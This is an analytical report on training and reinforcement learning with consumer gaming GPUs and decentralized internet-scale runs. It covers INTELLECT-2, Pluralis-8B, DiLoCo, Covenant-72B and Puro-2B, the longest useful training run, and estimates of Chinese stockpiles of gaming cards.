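This test is weak evidence about larger models because it used Qwen3-0.6B, which has only 0.6 billion parameters, or 1.2 gigabytes of 16-bit weights. The H100 has more than three times the memory bandwidth of one RTX 4090, so a single request limited by bandwidth should have taken over three times as long on the gaming card, but it took only 15% longer. The H100 generated about 500 of the roughly 2,800 tokens a second possible under the decode formula, probably because of software overhead. A model of several billion parameters would use the H100 more fully and might reduce the gaming cards'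 lead.

Dborin proposes pipeline parallelism for models too large for one card, with enough requests waiting to keep every card busy. He reports no test of this.

Old accelerators are also useful for jobs that can wait. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes serving a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 128 second-hand V100s, Nvidia data-centre chips from 2017. The V100s delivered about 3.2 times as much throughput per dollar of GPU cost as a system with new B200s. Electricity costs reduce that advantage, and the V100s were not always cheaper in total for long answers.

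### Reinforcement learning on scattered machines

Machines that generate rollouts don't need to be linked to one another. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, they keep working with the latest weights they have instead of waiting for the trainer, so their rollouts come from a slightly outdated model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the usual lag at two to five training steps.

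In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) at the company Prime Intellect tested whether using old weights to generate rollouts harms training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on rollouts from weights up to four steps out of date, and its rewards rose as they did in ordinary training. They then trained the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ-32B on mathematics and programming. A central cluster did the training while volunteers around the world generated the rollouts. Epoch AI counts more than 800 participating machines.

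In each round, the volunteers' machines produced 4,096 answers, 16 for each of 256 problems. Sending out the 62 gigabytes of new weights took 14 minutes on average. In the experiment with shorter answers, enough checked answers were ready about 22 minutes later, and the trainer also needed about 22 minutes per round. Because these stages overlapped, the trainer was seldom idle.

The volunteers' machines did about 4.5 times as much arithmetic as the trainer, or 82% of the two combined. One reason is that the trainer can't learn from a problem when its sixteen answers are all right or all wrong. The system discards those answers and requests more, which adds work for the volunteers but not for the trainer.

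A volunteer could cheat by running a smaller model, so each volunteer's machine sends a compact record of the model's internal calculations with its answers. A trusted machine then repeats part of the work and compares the results with the record. Checking can be up to a hundred times as fast as generating, because the trusted machine can process the whole finished answer in parallel.

INTELLECT-2 shows that machines without fast links between them can produce rollouts, but it is weaker evidence that gaming cards can. The workers used 16-bit weights, which take up 64 gigabytes, twice the memory of an RTX 5090, and some volunteers contributed full servers of H100s. The model also improved only slightly. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 76.6 to 78.8, and its score for following instructions fell from 83.4 to 81.5. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to the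 extensive reinforcement learning QwQ-32B had already had.

In July 2026, Miahi described a Pluralis run in which fourteen Macs in four countries generated every rollout and one B200, a data-centre chip, did the training. The model was LFM2.5-8B-A1B, a mixture of experts with 8.3 billion parameters. Miahi does not report how the computation was divided between the Macs and the B200.

Home internet connections were the main obstacle. The 8-bit weights come to 9 gigabytes, which takes about ten minutes to download at 100 megabits a second, and the trainer published a new version roughly every ten minutes. Most updates are too small to change a weight once it is rounded to 8 bits, so the trainer sent only the weights whose rounded value had changed, typically 0.55% of them. That reduced the download to 82 megabytes, which takes about seven seconds.

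The trainer rejected rollouts more than three versions old. The Macs and the B200 used different software and number formats, so the trainer also skipped certain updates where they assigned very different probabilities to the same token. Over 444 steps, or about 17 hours, the model's single-attempt accuracy on unseen biomedical questions rose from 29% to 63%. The B200 usually waited less than two seconds between steps, and thirteen or fourteen Macs were enough to keep it supplied.

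Miahi concludes that the slow connections had no notable effect, but he reports no matching run with data-centre GPUs generating the rollouts, so it is hard to tell whether the model would have learned more with them. The scoring was also lenient, since an answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. Every Mac had to hold the whole model, which was small enough for a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory.

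Slow machines may be less suited to longer tasks. If a trainer publishes a new version every ten minutes and accepts rollouts up to three versions old, a machine has about half an hour to finish each rollout. A Mac writing 12.5 tokens a second produces about 22,000 tokens in that time, so an agent that needs several hundred thousand tokens for one attempt would finish long after the limit. The trainer could publish versions less often or accept older rollouts, but Jaghouar and colleagues tested delays of only up to four steps.

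For a buyer with few accelerators, how the work is divided matters more than the cost per token. They could keep the accelerators for training and run the rollouts on machines that anyone can buy. With INTELLECT-2's split between training and rollouts, the same accelerators would support about 5.5 times as much reinforcement learning, provided the other machines could hold the model.

### Paying in days instead of dollars

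Pre-training can also run more slowly on cheaper hardware. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), a Brown University study, compares how long various machines would take to reproduce Pythia-1B, an open model with one billion parameters. Four H100s in a server costing about $130,000 would take 8 days, while two RTX 3090s in a desktop costing about $4,000 would take 108 days.

The gaming cards therefore take 13.5 times as long but cost about 1/32 as much to buy. If each machine lasts five years, the hardware cost of one run is about $240 on the desktop and $570 on the server. Electricity narrows the difference because the desktop runs much longer. At 350 watts per RTX 3090, 700 watts per H100 and ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the total is about $420 on the desktop and $620 on the server.

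Larger models make the exchange much worse. These are the training times in days for machines with eight GPUs:

| Model | Eight RTX 3090s | Eight H100s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Pythia-1B | 30 | 4 | 7.5 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 177 | 15 | 12 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,250 | 32 | 39 |

The H100's advantage in peak arithmetic is the same in every row, so the growing ratio probably reflects the RTX 3090's small memory and slow links. Khandelwal and colleagues used offloading software from 2024. At the speed RoundPipe reaches with an eight-billion-parameter model on eight RTX 4090s, training on the 300 billion tokens used for each Pythia model would take about 143 days, compared with 1,250. The RTX 4090's arithmetic rate is only a little over twice the RTX 3090's, so much of the improvement comes from software.

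Khandelwal and colleagues timed a few training steps and multiplied to estimate the length of a full run, so their figures don't include breakdowns or restarts. There is more time for both to occur in a 108-day run than in an eight-day run.

### The longest useful training run

Another drawback of a very long run is that hardware and methods improve while it continues, so a rival who starts later may finish with a better model. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) uses this to calculate how long a run is worth continuing.

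They consider a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline T, who buys hardware and starts training at time S. If the performance that a dollar buys grows at a rate g, the amount of computation finished by the deadline is proportional to:

e^(gS) × (T − S)

Starting later increases the first factor and reduces the second. The product is largest when T − S = 1/g, so the best run lasts 1/g years. Better training methods and growing budgets also reward a later start, and their rates add to the hardware's:

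longest useful run = 1 / (hardware rate + software rate + spending rate)

Each rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated on 5 November 2026, puts the growth in chip performance per dollar at 1.49 times a year and in training costs at 3.5 times. For software, Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed for a given result falls threefold a year, with a range of twofold to sixfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates close to threefold. The rates are therefore 0.40 for hardware, 1.25 for training costs and 1.10 for software. They add up to 2.75, which gives a limit of 0.36 years, or 4.4 months. If hardware growth were 1.37 times a year, the limit would be 4.5 months.

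Slower progress lengthens the limit:

| What improves while the developer waits | Sum of rates | Longest useful run |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, software and spending | 2.75 | 4.4 months |
| All three, at half these rates | 1.37 | 8.7 months |
| Hardware and software | 1.50 | 8.0 months |
| Software only | 1.10 | 10.9 months |
| Hardware only | 0.40 | 2.5 years |

Spending is the most doubtful of the three. Epoch AI now leaves it out, because a developer can add newly bought chips to a run in progress, so it has less reason to wait for a larger budget. Epoch AI also assumes slightly slower hardware growth, and estimates a limit of 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a calculation for developers who expand their hardware as money arrives but keep the original training method. At today's rates, their equation gives about six months. A limit of six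 to nine months therefore seems more realistic than 4.4.

*Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* calls two of the model's assumptions false. It also finds that past runs don't support the model's account of how developers choose a run's length, although those runs exceeded only the shortest of the model's limits. A reply to that essay concedes that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the drawbacks of a late release, but still argues that a limit of about a year will probably hold. A comment on *The longest training run* points out that developers can pause a run and resume it with better methods as well as better hardware, which would make long runs less wasteful.

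Exceeding the limit also loses little at first. By the same formula, a run twice the best length still achieves 74% of the best result by the deadline, but a run four times the best length achieves only 20%.

The calculation also helps a buyer who only wants to match an older model. Training Llama 3 70B on the 96 gaming cards at Tsinghua would take almost eleven years. If software keeps improving threefold a year, the owners could instead use the cards for something else for two and a quarter years, then train an equally good model in eleven months. They would finish in a little over three years, even with no new hardware.

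Training for longer helps much less against the leading developers, because their runs are already long. Epoch AI finds that training time for the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and would reach the nine-month limit around 2027. An H200 has 4.7 times the arithmetic rate of an RTX 5090. If a leader trains on H200s for four months and a buyer trains on RTX 5090s for eight, the buyer would still need more than twice as many cards as the leader to do the same amount of arithmetic.

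## Joining many consumer GPUs into one training run

A buyer who wants a larger model sooner has to put more gaming cards on the same job, and the cards need to exchange data while they work. Servers in a data centre do this over links of 400 gigabits to 3.2 terabits a second. Pluralis' *Overview*, which describes software that the company Pluralis Research built for training over the internet, reports that people who contribute machines to such runs usually have between 200 megabits and 1 gigabit a second. Their links are therefore 400 to 16,000 times slower.

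### What the machines exchange

The amount of traffic depends on how the machines divide the work. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains that data parallelism needs only one exchange per training step, while pipeline parallelism needs one wherever data passes from one machine's layers to the next machine's. Tensor parallelism needs one after every one or two matrix multiplications, because each machine has only part of each result.

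The next table applies this to Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters and 32 layers that Pluralis trained over the internet in 2026. Each training step covered 2,048 sequences of 4,096 tokens. The times are for sending uncompressed 32-bit numbers over a link of 200 megabits a second, the minimum speed for joining that run.

| Method | Data on one link | How often | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
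| Data parallelism | 550 gigabits | Once per step | 46 minutes |
| Pipeline parallelism | 0.67 gigabits each way | Once per sequence | 3.4 seconds each way |
| Tensor parallelism | 86 gigabits, in 128 exchanges | Once per sequence | 7 minutes |

Two machines splitting a whole training step between them would spend 46 minutes exchanging data under data parallelism, about two hours under pipeline parallelism and ten days under tensor parallelism.

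A faster link would not fully solve the problem for tensor parallelism, because every exchange also has a delay. The contributors to Pluralis-8B had a median delay of 28 milliseconds. With 128 exchanges per sequence, that adds 3.6 seconds of waiting, while a machine with four of the model's layers takes about 0.3 seconds to process a sequence. Developers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism inside a single server, where NVLink connects the chips. Spreading the experts of a mixture-of-experts model over several machines causes a similar problem, because the machines must exchange tokens in every layer.

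Data parallelism needs the fewest exchanges, but a developer can't keep adding machines this way indefinitely. If the batch stays the same size, each added machine leaves less work per machine between exchanges. A larger batch gives each machine more work, but beyond a certain size, the extra text in each step improves the model less and less. Large runs therefore combine the methods. Falcon-180B, for example, trained on 4,096 GPUs with 64-way data parallelism, 8-way pipeline parallelism and 8-way tensor parallelism.

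### Puro-2B: 96 gaming cards in one cluster

Luo and colleagues at Tsinghua used only data and pipeline parallelism for Puro-2B. Their servers had eight RTX 5090s each and a 400-gigabit network connection, 2,000 times as fast as the slowest links in the Pluralis-8B run. They began with 24 cards and moved to 96 when an investment firm, Yanfu Investments, provided more:

| | First phase | Second phase |
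|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 cards | 24 | 96 |
| Tokens | 439 billion | 960 billion |
| Duration | 10.4 days | 7.2 days |
| Pipeline stages | 2 | 4 |
| Copies of the model | 12 | 24 |
| Median speed per card | 238 TFLOP/s | 192 TFLOP/s |
| Cost | $1,840 | $5,050 |

The speeds are close to or above the card's 16-bit peak of 209.5 TFLOP/s because the group did 72% of the arithmetic in 8 bits. The peak for that mix is about 327 TFLOP/s, so the cards reached 73% of that peak in the first phase and 59% in the second.

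Each card slowed by 19% because the batch stayed at 6.3 million tokens while the number of cards quadrupled. Based on the token counts and durations, a training step took about 12.9 seconds on 24 cards and 4.1 seconds on 96, compared with 3.2 seconds under perfect scaling. Each card had a quarter as much text to process per step but still had to pool gradients for the whole model.

These two measurements allow a rough estimate for larger groups of cards. They are consistent with a training step that takes about 1.1 seconds of fixed overhead, plus time for arithmetic that the cards share equally. If that holds, each card in a group of 384 would run at less than half the speed of a card in the group of 24. A larger model would scale better, since it gives each card more arithmetic and can use larger batches.

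The group also had to divide the layers unevenly among the pipeline stages. Puro-2B has a large vocabulary, so its output layer takes as long to compute as several ordinary layers. In the second phase, three stages therefore had nine ordinary layers each, and the fourth had one ordinary layer and the output layer.

The total of about $6,900 also excludes evaluation, storage and the cost of training the small models that the group used to choose its data. It assumes that the buyer can pay for the cards by the hour. The group's rate is $0.31 per card-hour, about a fifth of which is for electricity. Over five years, the rest adds up to roughly $1 million for 96 cards and their servers. A laboratory that bought them would have to keep them busy for all five years to train models at Puro-2B's price.

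Some of the savings came from the training method and would be just as available on H200s. Luo and colleagues put better data later in the second phase and averaged six late versions of the model. They estimate that reaching the same scores with shuffled data and no averaging would have cost 2.4 times as much. On a model of nearly the same size, 8-bit arithmetic made training 1.36 times as fast, with only a small loss of quality.

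The run is still the clearest evidence that gaming cards can pre-train a model together, since all 96 cards were consumer hardware. It is weaker evidence for large models, because a model with two billion parameters fits comfortably on a few cards.

### How far could one cluster grow?

*Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2024) estimates how large a training run the gaming cards of 2012 could have supported. The estimate uses the GTX 580, which has 3 gigabytes of memory and performs about 1.6 trillion operations a second. Two of these cards trained AlexNet, the image-recognition model that helped start the deep-learning boom.

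In the simulation, GTX 580s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in three months while keeping at least 80% of their highest achievable utilisation. The run would have needed 16 million cards, which alone would have cost about $5 billion. Erdil and Besiroglu compare a run of this size to GPT-4, which was trained on about 20,000 A100s that they estimate cost $400 million. The best arrangement of the GTX 580s combined 1,024-way data parallelism, 32-way pipeline parallelism and 512-way tensor parallelism.

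By this calculation, a buyer with enough money and enough weak cards could do a very large training run. But the simulation assumes ideal conditions, including a guessed delay of 5 microseconds between any two cards. Light travels only about a kilometre through optical fibre in that time, so the 16 million cards would need to be close together on an excellent network.

Breakdowns would be harder to manage. If each card caused interruptions as often as the 16,384 H100s that trained Llama 3 405B, a cluster of 16 million cards would have one about every 11 seconds. The 67,000 RTX 5090s that could do the same run in ninety days would have one about every 45 minutes. Developers could cope with the lower rate by saving the model often and keeping spare cards ready.

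The simulation's results for 2012 don't carry over directly to a large cluster of RTX 5090s, which would run into communication limits sooner unless the buyer spent more on networking. The simulated GTX 580 could perform about 1,600 operations in the time it took to exchange one byte with another server. An RTX 5090 in the Tsinghua cluster could perform about 17,000, because its arithmetic is much faster and eight cards share one network connection. An H100 with the 100-gigabyte network connection that Erdil and Besiroglu describe could perform about 10,000.

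### Ordinary training over the internet would take 5,000 years

Cards that nobody can put in one building have to use the internet. Epoch AI calculated what would happen if home users trained a model like DeepSeek-V3 with ordinary data parallelism, using a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second:

- The model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 steps.
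- In each step, a machine has to send and receive 32 bits for each of the 671 billion parameters. That comes to 43 trillion bits, or about 8 days at 60 megabits a second.
- 235,000 steps of 8 days each take more than 5,000 years.

This total includes no computation time, so faster chips would not reduce it. At the same upload speed, machines could synchronise a model of at most about 600 million parameters in ten minutes.

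### Exchanging updates less often

Machines can avoid most of this traffic by working alone for longer. In DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, training proceeds in rounds:

1. Every participant starts with the same weights and trains alone on its own data for a set number of steps.
2. Each participant subtracts its new weights from the starting weights to get its overall change.
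3. The participants average their changes and use the result to update the starting weights, so that everyone begins the next round with the same model.

This differs from ordinary training because the copies drift apart during each round. But Epoch AI reports that Douillard and colleagues could let participants work alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of performance. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, this would reduce communication time from 5,000 years to about 11. Sending 4 bits per parameter instead of 32 would reduce that to about 16 months. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends different parts of the model at different times, so machines can keep training during most of the transfers.

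Participants can also leave out most of each update. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe training a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet this way. Each participant worked alone for 30 steps, or 20 minutes. Its software then divided the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block. Each number sent took 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position, so a block needed 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Each participant saved the changes it left out and added them to its next update, so small changes could build up until they were large enough to send.

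Lidin and colleagues report that exchanging updates took an average of 70 seconds per round, so the GPUs were training about 94.5% of the time. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier run by Prime Intellect with a ten-billion-parameter model, participants trained for about 38 minutes and then exchanged updates for 8.3 minutes, so their GPUs were training about 82% of the time.

The 70 seconds are hard to reconcile with the connection speeds that Lidin and colleagues give, 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. At their compression ratio, one update is about 2 gigabytes, and each participant has to download up to 19 of them. Downloading 19 would take ten minutes at 500 megabits a second. These limits may apply to each GPU instead of each participant. If so, a participant with eight GPUs would have had about 4 gigabits a second for downloads, much more than most homes have.

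### Splitting the layers over the internet

DiLoCo and its variants reduce communication enough for a home connection, but every participant still needs enough memory for the whole model. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, training a 72-billion-parameter model takes 1.15 terabytes, the combined memory of 36 RTX 5090s.

Pipeline parallelism deals with the memory problem because each machine holds only a few layers, but the machines have to exchange data for every sequence instead of once or twice an hour. SWARM, a 2023 method by Ryabinin and colleagues, relies on this exchange becoming less of a bottleneck as models grow, which they call the square-cube law.

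Suppose a model represents each token as d numbers. The weight matrices in one layer then contain about 12d² numbers, so the arithmetic per token grows with the square of d. Each machine passes on only d numbers per token. Doubling d doubles the traffic but quadruples the arithmetic, so a link half as fast relative to the chip's speed is enough to keep the chip busy. Adding layers to each machine also helps, since it increases the arithmetic and leaves the traffic unchanged.

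Pluralis-8B had a d of 5,120, still far too small for home connections. An RTX 5090 could perform about 8 million operations in the time one byte takes to arrive at 200 megabits a second. A machine with four of the model's layers performs only about 100,000 operations per uncompressed byte, so it would spend nearly all its time waiting for data.

Pluralis closed this gap by changing the model. *Agora*, the company's paper on the run, explains that each layer can add to its input only in a small number of fixed directions, which all machines know in advance. A sender can then describe each token with about 51 numbers instead of 5,120, and the receiver can reconstruct the full output exactly. This cuts the traffic by a factor of 100 and raises the amount of computation per byte sent to roughly 10 million operations. The transfer now takes about 0.03 seconds instead of 3.4, plus the delay on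 the connection.

The model had seven pipeline stages, each with several machines that held copies of the same layers. These copies had to stay similar, but one layer has about 310 million weights, which would take nearly a minute to send at 200 megabits a second. The machines therefore averaged only 5% of their weights every 20 steps, in the background while training continued. Averaging every weight once took 400 steps.

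A separate program sent each sequence through the pipeline and chose an available machine at every stage. It gave faster machines more work and skipped any that had failed. This let the run continue through 669 arrivals and 607 departures of contributors over 40 days.

In tests with a one-billion-parameter model, Pluralis deliberately made machines drop out of the averaging. Learning slowed noticeably when fewer than about 85% of the machines completed each round, and recovered once the faulty ones were gone. In the real run, any machine that failed two of its last three rounds was removed.

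### What slow links cost

Methods that exchange less data generally need more arithmetic to reach the same quality. Epoch AI cites 2025 measurements of DiLoCo by Charles and colleagues, in which going from one participant to eight had the same effect as reducing the training computation by a factor of 1.5. On the same trend, the factor would be 1.8 for 20 participants. Epoch AI extends the trend to 10,000 participants and gets a factor of about six, but this figure deserves little weight because it extrapolates more than a thousandfold.

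The penalty is larger for gaming cards than for accelerators because it depends on the number of participants, not their speed. Replacing each fast machine with four slow ones provides the same amount of arithmetic, but on this trend that arithmetic is about a quarter less effective at training the model.

The Covenant-72B results suggest that the loss of quality from training over the internet can be modest with a small number of participants. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023, despite training on about half as many tokens. It scored lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, at 80.6% to Llama's 84.3%. The two models used different training data, and data had improved since 2023, so these scores can't isolate the effect of training over the internet.

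Pluralis-8B lost efficiency mainly because its chips had to wait. According to an early snapshot of Pluralis's public dashboard for the run, the machines processed 4.27 tokens for every trillion operations they could theoretically perform. Eight H100s training a similar model in one server processed 6.74, so the internet run was about 63% as efficient. The final paper gives the same percentage for the run's steady state.

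The dashboard also showed a utilisation of 20.5% for the run, compared with 40% for the central H100s. These two percentages don't seem to use the same method, so the comparison in tokens, which shows a smaller gap, is fairer. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, 6.74 tokens per trillion operations corresponds to a utilisation of about 32%.

Most of the loss occurred in the five middle stages, the only ones open to contributors:

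| Stage | Wait for data per batch | Calculation per batch | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (Pluralis only) | 19 ms | 293 ms | 39% |
| Middle five (shared) | 128–150 ms | 255–306 ms | 19–22% |
| Last (Pluralis only) | 23 ms | 501 ms | 36% |

The machines at both ends had data-centre connections and came close to the utilisation of a conventional cluster. The shared stages reached about half that level, partly because Pluralis deliberately gave them more machines than they needed, in case some left.

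Contributors with longer delays completed up to 40% fewer batches per minute than those with the shortest. But the machines with the shortest delays also tended to have better chips, so delay accounts for only part of that difference. Bandwidth above the 200-megabit minimum made no difference to the number of batches completed.

*Agora* also reports that the model learned almost as well as it would have in a conventional cluster. The comparison run used the same restricted layers and partial averaging, so it measures the effect of unreliable machines but not any harm from the compression. The comparison covered fewer than half of the 60,000 training steps.

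### Whose chips did the work?

Some of the best-known runs demonstrate training over the internet but not training on gaming cards. The operation counts in this table come from Epoch AI for INTELLECT-1 and from *Agora* for Pluralis-8B. The others use the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Hardware | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
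| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 112 H100s | Contributors approved in advance |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least eight B200s per participant | At least 70 participants, open to anyone |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | Gaming, professional and data-centre cards | Pluralis and 176 outside operators |
| Pluralis-13B | 13 billion | 62 billion | 5 × 10²¹ | Mixed, with no published breakdown | Pluralis' contributors |

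INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B ran entirely on data-centre chips. Participants in Covenant-72B earned rewards through a blockchain, and a checking program scored their updates by whether they improved the model. Each round had at most 20 participants and 16.9 on average, so the run typically used at least 135 B200s. Covenant-72B is evidence that people who already have accelerators can pool them without a shared building or a fast private network, but a buyer who can't get accelerators could not have joined.

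Pluralis-8B is much closer to a test of gaming cards. *Agora* describes the contributors' machines as mostly consumer GPUs. Of the 330 machines that took part, 55% used RTX 4090s or 5090s, 22% used L40S cards, which Nvidia makes for data centres, and 23% used professional workstation cards.

Gaming cards' share was far smaller when measured by computing power. The first and last stages ran on 24 of Pluralis' own cloud machines, with an average peak of 504 TFLOP/s each, which matches the RTX PRO 6000. Pluralis also had four machines in each of the five middle stages. If those were the same type, the company supplied about 56% of the run's peak computing power and the contributors 44%. (In the early dashboard snapshot, Pluralis supplied 92%.) Based on the mix of cards connected in late May, gaming cards accounted for about 30% of the contributors' share, or roughly an eighth of the total.

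The share of RTX 4090s and 5090s among connected contributor machines also fell during the run, from about 49% in late May to about 40% by late June, while the L40S became the most common card.

Few of these machines were ordinary home computers. Half of them had more than about 500 gigabytes of host memory, twice what a consumer desktop can hold, and their median download speed was about 700 megabits a second. Many were probably rented servers. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes the company's runs in general as using a mix of home GPUs, cloud machines and hardware rented out by small operators.

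Pluralis-13B, from September 2026, adds little evidence on this question. Pluralis describes it as a systems test of a new design in which machines pass data directly to each other instead of through a central program. The run stopped after 62.4 billion tokens and used about a sixth as much computation as Pluralis-8B.

An earlier run relied more heavily on consumer hardware. Pluralis reports that more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs around the world helped train a 7.5-billion-parameter model in 2025. The run processed 36.6 billion tokens, which took about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations. The 96 cards at Tsinghua performed ten times as many operations for Puro-2B, though the 1,700 GPUs were probably never all connected at once.

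The runs also depended on central services to different degrees. In Pluralis-8B, no contributor held the complete model, but the company's cloud machines ran the first and last stages, so all the text had to pass through them. Shutting them down would have stopped the run, even if every gaming card had stayed online. Pluralis also decided who could join.

### One room or many?

For a buyer with enough space and electricity, putting gaming cards in one place is far more efficient than spreading them across many sites. The machines in Pluralis-8B had a combined peak equal to about 190 RTX 5090s and took 40 days to perform 3.1 × 10²² operations. At the speed the Tsinghua group reached with 96 cards, about half as many, the same work would take about 19 days. The group's 8-bit arithmetic explains some of this difference, and their cards might run somewhat less efficiently on a model four times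 the size.

Scattered cards make more sense for a buyer who can't gather them in one place or doesn't want anyone to notice them. Such a buyer could also put eight gaming cards in each server and spread out only the servers. Each server would keep the model in host memory, as RoundPipe does, and exchange compressed updates with the others every few hours.

A rough calculation suggests that linked servers of gaming cards could train even a model the size of Covenant-72B. Each participant in that run had eight B200s and processed about 9,800 tokens a second. RoundPipe trains a 32-billion-parameter model at 5,516 tokens a second on eight RTX 4090s. If speed falls in proportion to model size, it would train a 72-billion-parameter model at about 2,500 tokens a second, so four gaming-card servers could replace one B200 server. Each would need about 80 minutes for a round of 30 steps instead of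 20, so the same exchange of updates would take a smaller share of the time.

To match Covenant-72B's average of 17 participants, the buyer would need about 68 servers, or 540 RTX 4090s. Having four times as many participants would reduce efficiency by about a quarter if the trend that Charles and colleagues measured applies, raising the total to around 90 servers. Each server would need about 1.4 terabytes of host memory, based on RoundPipe's 20 bytes per parameter. Downloads would also grow with the number of servers unless the software averaged the updates in transit.

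This is only a calculation, since RoundPipe's published tests stop well short of fully training a 72-billion-parameter model, and its speed may depend on lower-precision arithmetic. The resulting model would also be only roughly as good as Llama 2 70B. Covenant-72B used about a thirteenth of the compute used to train Llama 3 70B, so matching that 2024 model in the same time would take more than a thousand such servers.

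Adapting an existing model over slow links takes much less work. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) describes a method for fine-tuning open models, or continuing their pre-training, on consumer GPUs connected over the internet. It reports up to nine times the throughput from compressing the data sent between pipeline stages, and more than 40 times when the machines also compress the updates sent between copies of the model. The adapted models were at least as good as those trained without compression. These gains are relative to uncompressed training over the same slow links, so a single eight-card server may still finish sooner.

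## How much consumer hardware a buyer could gather

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, based on the hardware and the length of the run. In the second phase of the Puro-2B run, each RTX 5090 at Tsinghua sustained 192 trillion operations a second. At that rate, one card performs 1.5 × 10²¹ operations in ninety days (7.8 million seconds), so a run on GPT-4's scale would need about 14,000 cards to finish in that time. They would fill 1,760 eight-card servers and draw 8 megawatts, not counting the servers' other components or the cooling.

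A model of that size would probably run more slowly than Puro-2B did. Puro-2B fits on a few cards, but a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, needs 10.7 terabytes for its weights and training state at the usual 16 bytes per parameter, or the combined memory of about 335 RTX 5090s. Each copy would span about 42 servers, which would exchange intermediate results over network connections, with eight cards sharing each connection. Splitting the layers among so many cards also leaves more cards idle while the pipeline fills and empties. If each card interrupted training as often as Meta's H100s did for Llama 3 405B, the run would stop about every three and a half hours.

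Some things improve with size, since larger models have wider layers that make better use of each card. Still, the 15–35% of peak that Epoch AI assumes for pre-training in general is a safer guide than the 59% at Tsinghua. These are the card counts for ninety-day runs at both rates:

| Run | Operations | RTX 5090s at Puro-2B's speed | RTX 5090s at 15–35% of peak | Power for the cards at Puro-2B's speed |
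|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 14,000 | 24,000–55,000 | 8 MW |
| Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 10²⁶ | 67,000 | 110,000–260,000 | 39 MW |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 335,000 | 560,000–1.3 million | 193 MW |

The training run for xAI's Grok 4 is the largest that Epoch AI knows of. The Claude figure comes from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. On 4 December 2026 he said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some took much less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). On the forum LessWrong, backslashN notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there points out that because McCandlish said only "most", the largest Claude models may have used more.

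But someone with 67,000 gaming cards could not expect to train a Claude model. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. Developers find those algorithms by experiment, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the experiments take a lot of computing power. A buyer without these algorithms would need hardware for the experiments as well as for the final training run.

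A GPT-4-scale training run is also small by current standards. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that, in December 2025, the largest AI data centre could complete more than 20 such runs a month. The 14,000 gaming cards would need ninety days for a run that this site could complete in a day and a half.

### What IAPS expected Chinese buyers to do

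The think tank IAPS simulated how many high-end gaming cards Chinese buyers could stockpile by 2035 if they tried to get as many as possible. It published the study before OpenAI released GPT-5.

In the baseline scenario, the buyers import cards legally but limit their purchases to avoid provoking stricter US controls. IAPS considers this likely if the controls on Chinese chipmaking largely succeed and export policy on gaming cards stays much the same. In the second scenario, the buyers invest massively and keep broad access to the market. IAPS treats this as an upper bound and calls it implausible, because the US government would respond to imports on that scale. In the third, better enforcement limits legal purchases, and the buyers turn partly to smuggling.

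The simulations suggest that a well-funded effort could build a supercomputer of hundreds of thousands or even millions of gaming cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that number to roughly a third. IAPS estimates that data-centre chips would be about three times as fast as gaming cards at training large models in 2025, and about five times as fast by 2035. It expects the stockpile to provide at most about a fifth as much computing power as China's own AI chips. That would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to match the computing power IAPS expected GPT-5 to need, but too little to keep up with the leading developers.

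Purchases have since reached the upper part of that range in much less than ten years. *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*, a Tom's Hardware summary of an October 2026 *Financial Times* report, puts them at more than a million gaming and workstation cards. That total is spread across many companies, whereas IAPS was estimating what one coordinated effort could collect. A million cards would be many times the number needed for a GPT-4-scale run, but somebody would have to put tens of thousands of them in one place.

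The speed estimate looks too favourable to gaming cards. RoundPipe's results imply that H200s would be about four times as fast as RTX 4090s at training models that a single server can handle, and that Blackwell Ultra chips would be about ten times as fast. The tenfold gap is already twice what IAPS forecast for 2035, although a Blackwell Ultra chip costs far more.

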